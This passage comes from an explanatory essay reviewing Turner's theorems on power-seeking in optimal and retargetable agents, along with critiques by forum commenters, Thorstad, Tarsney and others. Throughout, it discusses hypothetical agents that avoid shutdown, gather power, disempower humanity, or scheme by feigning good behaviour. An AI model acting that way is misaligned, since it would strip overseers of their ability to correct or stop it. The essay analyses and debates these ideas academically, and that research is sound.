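Turner replied more generally that nobody can choose the description at will. The agent's design determines which states it can distinguish and which actions it can take, the world determines what those actions do, and together they fix the MDP. He considered a critic who splits Pac-Man's "game over" screen into an astronomical number of variants. Most goals would then favour dying at once, but only if the agent's reward function could distinguish the variants, which one can check. The same reply applies to splitting shutdown into ten states.

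Another researcher thought this only moved the arbitrary choice to the design of the agent. One could build a Pac-Man player with three states (the start, being caught by the red ghost, and living happily ever after), and surviving would then keep no more options open than dying. The researcher still expected designers to settle on similar models, because they want models that are simple but good enough to play well. Turner agreed that there is no single correct encoding. He said forecasters should consider which designs people are likely to build and which goals each is likely to have, then apply the theorems to each design, which can be done without running a dangerous agent.

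This is a good answer to the charge that POWER is subjective, but it also means that nobody can use the theorems to predict anything about a future system without knowing how that system represents the world. The chatbot is an awkward case because the full transcript is a natural state for a system that reads and writes text.

### Which environments do the theorems cover?

The commenter also objected that the paper never describes in simple terms which environments it covers. After more than 40 hours of reading and discussion, the commenter had counted about 19 non-trivial definitions and still couldn't tell when the abstract's main claim applied. In the June version, that claim was that, for most beliefs about the agent's goal, one should expect optimal policies to seek power "in these environments".

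The commenter's test case was a car on a one-way street with five positions. At each position the car can stay or move forward, it can never go back, and the last position stands for shutdown. With uniform IID rewards and γ just below 1, the figures are:

| Position | Chance that moving on is optimal | POWER if it stays | POWER if it moves on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/5 | 5/6 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
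| 3 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Staying always preserves more POWER, but at the first three positions moving on is better for most goals. Turner replied that the example supported him, because from the first position the car goes all the way to shutdown under only one goal in five. Both were right, since the theorem predicts where the car will end up and the commenter was asking about each move.

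When asked which condition the street violates, Turner said that the two actions must lead to long-run patterns with no states in common, and admitted that the paper had left this rule out. On the street the patterns overlap, because a car that stays can still go everywhere that a car that moves on can go. The version accepted by NeurIPS includes the rule, in a passage where Turner and colleagues describe a "fork in the road" and suggest that such forks are reasonably common when actions are irreversible.

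A second correction concerned a robot in a room with a vase. The June version suggested that optimal policies tend not to break the vase, because breaking it removes options. The commenter pointed out that for every goal that rewards an intact vase, there is a mirror-image goal that rewards a broken one. Turner conceded that he had put the claim badly and meant that most agents won't break the vase *immediately*, and the accepted version includes that word. This claim is much weaker, since it doesn't rule out breaking the vase later. The commenter still disagreed, but the narrower claim is sound if an intact vase doesn't block the robot's way. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still follow every route it could have taken after breaking it, and it can also break the vase later.

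Randomness is a more serious problem. The commenter proposed a Pac-Man in which at least one ghost always moves at random. Being caught leads with certainty to one final screen, but no way of staying alive makes any particular screen certain. Swapping states only changes which state each probability belongs to, so it can't turn several possible outcomes into a certain one. The futures of a living Pac-Man therefore contain no copy of the "game over" future, and the theorem doesn't apply.

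The conclusion can fail where the proof doesn't apply, as a small game shows. Suppose dying leads to screen X, and a surviving player chooses between two strategies, one ending on screen A or B with equal chances and the other on C or D. The rewards 10, 9, 7, 1 and 0 are assigned to the five screens in every possible order. Dying is optimal whenever X gets 10 or 9, and in two-thirds of the cases where X gets 7. That makes 64 of the 120 arrangements, so most of this orbit favours dying. This happens because a survivor's expected reward is the average of two screens' rewards, while a player who dies gets the full reward of X. With uniform IID rewards, survival is still favoured, and dying is optimal for only 23 goals in 60 (about 38%). The older, weaker kind of claim therefore still holds in this game, although the claim about every orbit fails.

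Turner and colleagues kept Pac-Man as an example. In their list of future work, they added that irregular randomness can make the theorem's matching requirement hard to satisfy, and that results for "almost similar" sets would help.

Another reader defended the paper's scope. This reader agreed that the paper never formally states which environments it covers, but thought the condition was easy to give: somewhere in the environment there must be two actions, one of which leads to a larger set of long-run behaviours that includes a copy of the other's. The reader found this class of environments intuitive and thought it captured many of the real situations that worry people. The condition is a fair summary for deterministic environments, provided Turner's rule about overlap is added.

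The commenter also warned people not to cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk, saying that the only instrumental goal it really deals with is self-preservation. Turner agreed with the advice about citation but thought that by 2021 nobody needed to hear it again. He disagreed with nearly everything else in the comment and said he had already hedged his claims more carefully than most researchers do.

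## How the result has been judged since 2022

In 2021 Turner defended the theorems against critics of their scope. He later objected to an assumption behind every version of them, that a reward function describes what an agent wants.

### Reward as a training signal

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning from which Turner took his model, a system tries actions and receives numerical rewards, which an algorithm uses to adjust the system's neural network. In a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argued that this adjustment is mainly what reward does. If a robot is rewarded for picking up trash, each reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those for recognising trash and moving towards it. The trained robot may have goals involving trash, tidiness, or something else that accompanied reward in training. It need not represent the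 reward number at all, let alone try to maximise it.

Turner gave a more technical version in a March 2024 memo, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (x-risk means existential risk). He wrote that in the update equations of a widely used training algorithm, reward roughly sets how strongly each recorded action changes the network.

If he is right, the most direct way of applying the theorems to real systems fails. The theorems describe the policies that are optimal for most reward functions. Using them to predict how a trained system will behave means assuming that training finds a near-optimal policy and that the system keeps maximising the same reward in new situations. On 16 May 2023 Turner added a notice to the top of *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. He called the post beautiful and correct in its narrow technical claims, but "practically irrelevant to alignment",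 and warned that its picture of reward could damage readers' intuitions.

Years earlier, a forum critic had told Turner that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all, because an optimal policy is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner disagreed at the time but later wrote that not listening had been a serious error. He still thought the theorems might be informative about goals that a system represents internally and uses to plan.

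Turner's argument separates reward from goals, but it doesn't show that trained systems have no goals. If a system does plan towards a goal, the swapping argument applies to that goal as much as it did to a reward function. But nobody can infer the system's likely goals from the reward function its designers wrote. Other forum writers thought Turner had overstated his case. One doubted that many researchers had made the mistake he described, and another said that his claims hold only for a narrow class of learning algorithms and that language models do pursue reward.

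### From optimal to retargetable

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. It covers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function or a list of weights, and returns the probability of each outcome. Given a small set of outcomes A and a larger set B, the procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed way of shuffling the setting turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. By the same counting as in the 2021 argument, at least as many settings in each orbit then favour B as favour A. If *n* shuffles do this and their results never coincide, at least *n* times as many settings favour B.

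In their smallest example, Pac-Man's behaviour depends on a number from 1 to 6. At 1 he runs into a ghost and dies, and at any other number he survives. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers turns the one fatal setting into five safe ones. The example involves no goal or reward. Even an agent that seeks the *worst* outcome fits the pattern. If the possible endings are death, a cherry and an apple, such an agent dies only when death has the lowest utility, which happens in two of the six rankings.

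The condition is broad, but it is also close to the conclusion. A program that picks one of the three endings at random counts as retargetable because no setting makes death more likely than survival, even though changing its setting does nothing. The theorem follows from the condition by a short counting step, and the hard part is showing that a real training process meets the condition.

Turner and Tadepalli try to do this for *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. They argue from the game's structure and train no agents. They consider rewards that depend only on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any of them would leave the room under most of these reward functions.

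But designers rarely reward individual screens, so the paper also considers a reward that assigns separate weights to keys, swords, torches and amulets. It shuffles only these weights, which partly answers the worry that a shuffled reward function might be impossible to write down. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room under any weights, so changing them can't retarget it to the rooms beyond. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because a key has a higher weight than a sword, swapping the two weights makes it leave.

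This last step doesn't quite work as Turner and Tadepalli describe it. Their list of what the better algorithm can achieve includes holding a key and a sword together, which beats a key alone whenever both weights are positive. An agent that reliably found its best option would leave under every such setting, and no swap would be needed. Their conclusion that better exploration makes leaving more common still holds. They also speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

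It also matters what a change of setting can redirect. If the player must first move down the ladder to survive, a procedure that can be retargeted among the five first moves will choose one of the other four under most settings, and the player will die. A procedure that can be retargeted among later outcomes will usually choose the ladder, because most outcomes require staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second kind both more useful and more worrying.

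### Counting the goals that fit the training

An agent's training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) account for this in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* by assuming that the agent learns some goal compatible with its training. They argue formally that it is then likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that this result is analytic and replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another.

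In his 2024 memo, Turner also questions this kind of reasoning. He mainly criticises the argument that training will probably produce "schemers", systems that feign good behaviour while pursuing other ends, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. He quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who say that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. For example, networks can learn to add four-digit numbers from examples. Yet of all the functions that fit those examples perfectly, the share that also get more than half of new problems right is too small to calculate with standard high-precision tools. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so counting functions is a poor way to predict which one it will find.

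In a footnote, Turner calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and lists the 2021 and 2022 papers. He also says he misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He judges the papers more kindly as mathematics, and says on his website that he is still proud of the first one.

The addition example refutes the inference from what most functions do to what a trained network will probably do, because experiments have shown how networks handle addition. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which goals training favours in highly capable agents, so setting the counting argument aside leaves that question open. Turner largely agrees. He says he is not arguing that alignment is easy, and he excludes systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous agents. When a commenter asked about very long reinforcement learning aimed at real outcomes, he answered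 that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency might well produce it.

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested any prediction of these theorems on trained agents. Clark writes that power-seeking has been measured only in small grid worlds, and that it is an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### From keeping options open to disempowering humanity

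Philosophers have asked what would follow even if the theorems did apply. In 2024 Thorstad complained that such models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to the reasons against doing so. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops the criticism by separating three claims:

- Certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals.
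- A wide range of agents will pursue those things.
- They will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim. Money would help with most of Thorstad's goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

Turner's theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. The further step to gathering resources at other agents' expense is explicitly a conjecture in the 2021 paper. Thorstad adds that avoiding shutdown mainly helps explain why people couldn't stop a system that already wanted to take over, and does little to explain why it would want to. He also cites Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off options because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

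The best reply is that an agent with a reason to avoid shutdown also has a reason to weaken whoever can shut it down. Thorstad accepts that the argument would succeed if agents thought they had to disempower others completely to be safe. But how far an agent would go depends on what it would gain and what else it values. The orbit argument can't show how far, because it counts the goals that favour an action without measuring how strongly they favour it.

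In his second challenge, a thought experiment, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, like counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but never leave the network. In Turner's textbook grid, a very patient agent accepts shutdown for only 1 goal in 11, but entering a Dreamland of 90 states would be best for 9 goals in 10. If we trust this count, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. We could object that a clever agent would see that the 90 states are all much the same, but then we would no longer be trusting the kind of count that made shutdown look unlikely.

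A defender of the theorems should take the second option and count only differences the agent cares about. Dreamland then counts as a single option, and avoiding it is again best for most goals. This is close to Turner's reply about splitting Pac-Man's "game over" screen. But counting this way requires knowing something about the agent's values first, and Thorstad thinks such knowledge may change the answer altogether.

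He illustrates this with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him the values of a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but barely changes how likely he is to commit a crime. Similarly, most rearrangements of a shutdown-accepting agent's values would make it resist shutdown, but that doesn't mean its designers were lucky that it accepts shutdown.

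In 2021 Turner said that designers need a specific reason to think their chosen goal is an exception. Thorstad suggests that a superintelligent system with reasonable but imperfect training could learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being switched off, which would be such a reason. His argument is stronger than his evidence, which is that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused on moral grounds when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that the model can state the right reasons, but it is weak evidence about what a far more capable agent would do when those reasons got in the way of its task.

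### A defence with decision trees

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to establish what is true in the thesis without relying on reinforcement learning. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and maximises expected utility over the final outcomes. It has more power at a given point in the tree if it can bring about a wider set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over outcomes.

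To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utilities at random. Swapping two outcomes must leave the probabilities unchanged, no region of possible utilities may have zero probability, and the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. He then compares four ways in which one position can offer more power than another:

| The stronger position offers | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
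|---|---|
| Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | More likely than the weaker one |
| Every such lottery, with room to improve in every direction | Almost certain |
| A relabelled copy of the weaker one's lotteries, and more | At least as likely as the weaker one |
| A relabelled copy, with room to improve in every direction | More likely than the weaker one |

Tarsney acknowledges that the relabelled copies correspond closely to Turner's symmetry argument, but Tarsney's version needs no discount rate and no rewards along the way. It also gives a limited result about degree, since in the second case any such agent would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

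Many pairs of positions fit none of the four descriptions, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power could predict what random agents prefer. With four possible outcomes, for example, one position might let an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely, while a second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. The game with random ghosts has the same problem, because whether most goals favour survival there depends on how the rewards are distributed.

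The ranking becomes clear again near the top. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position is better under any utility function, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to be more predictive if some future systems have a good chance of gaining such power, and less predictive if they operate among many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they want.

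This answers part of Thorstad's demand for an argument about extreme power, but only for agents whose goals we know almost nothing about. Thorstad denies that we will know so little about trained systems. Tarsney leaves that question open, and says future systems may predictably have values that make them disinclined to seek power.

Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's power has to come at the expense of another's. If friends ordering a pizza would each accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the order without taking it from the others. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense once agents want different things and won't give way, but he hasn't proved when that happens.
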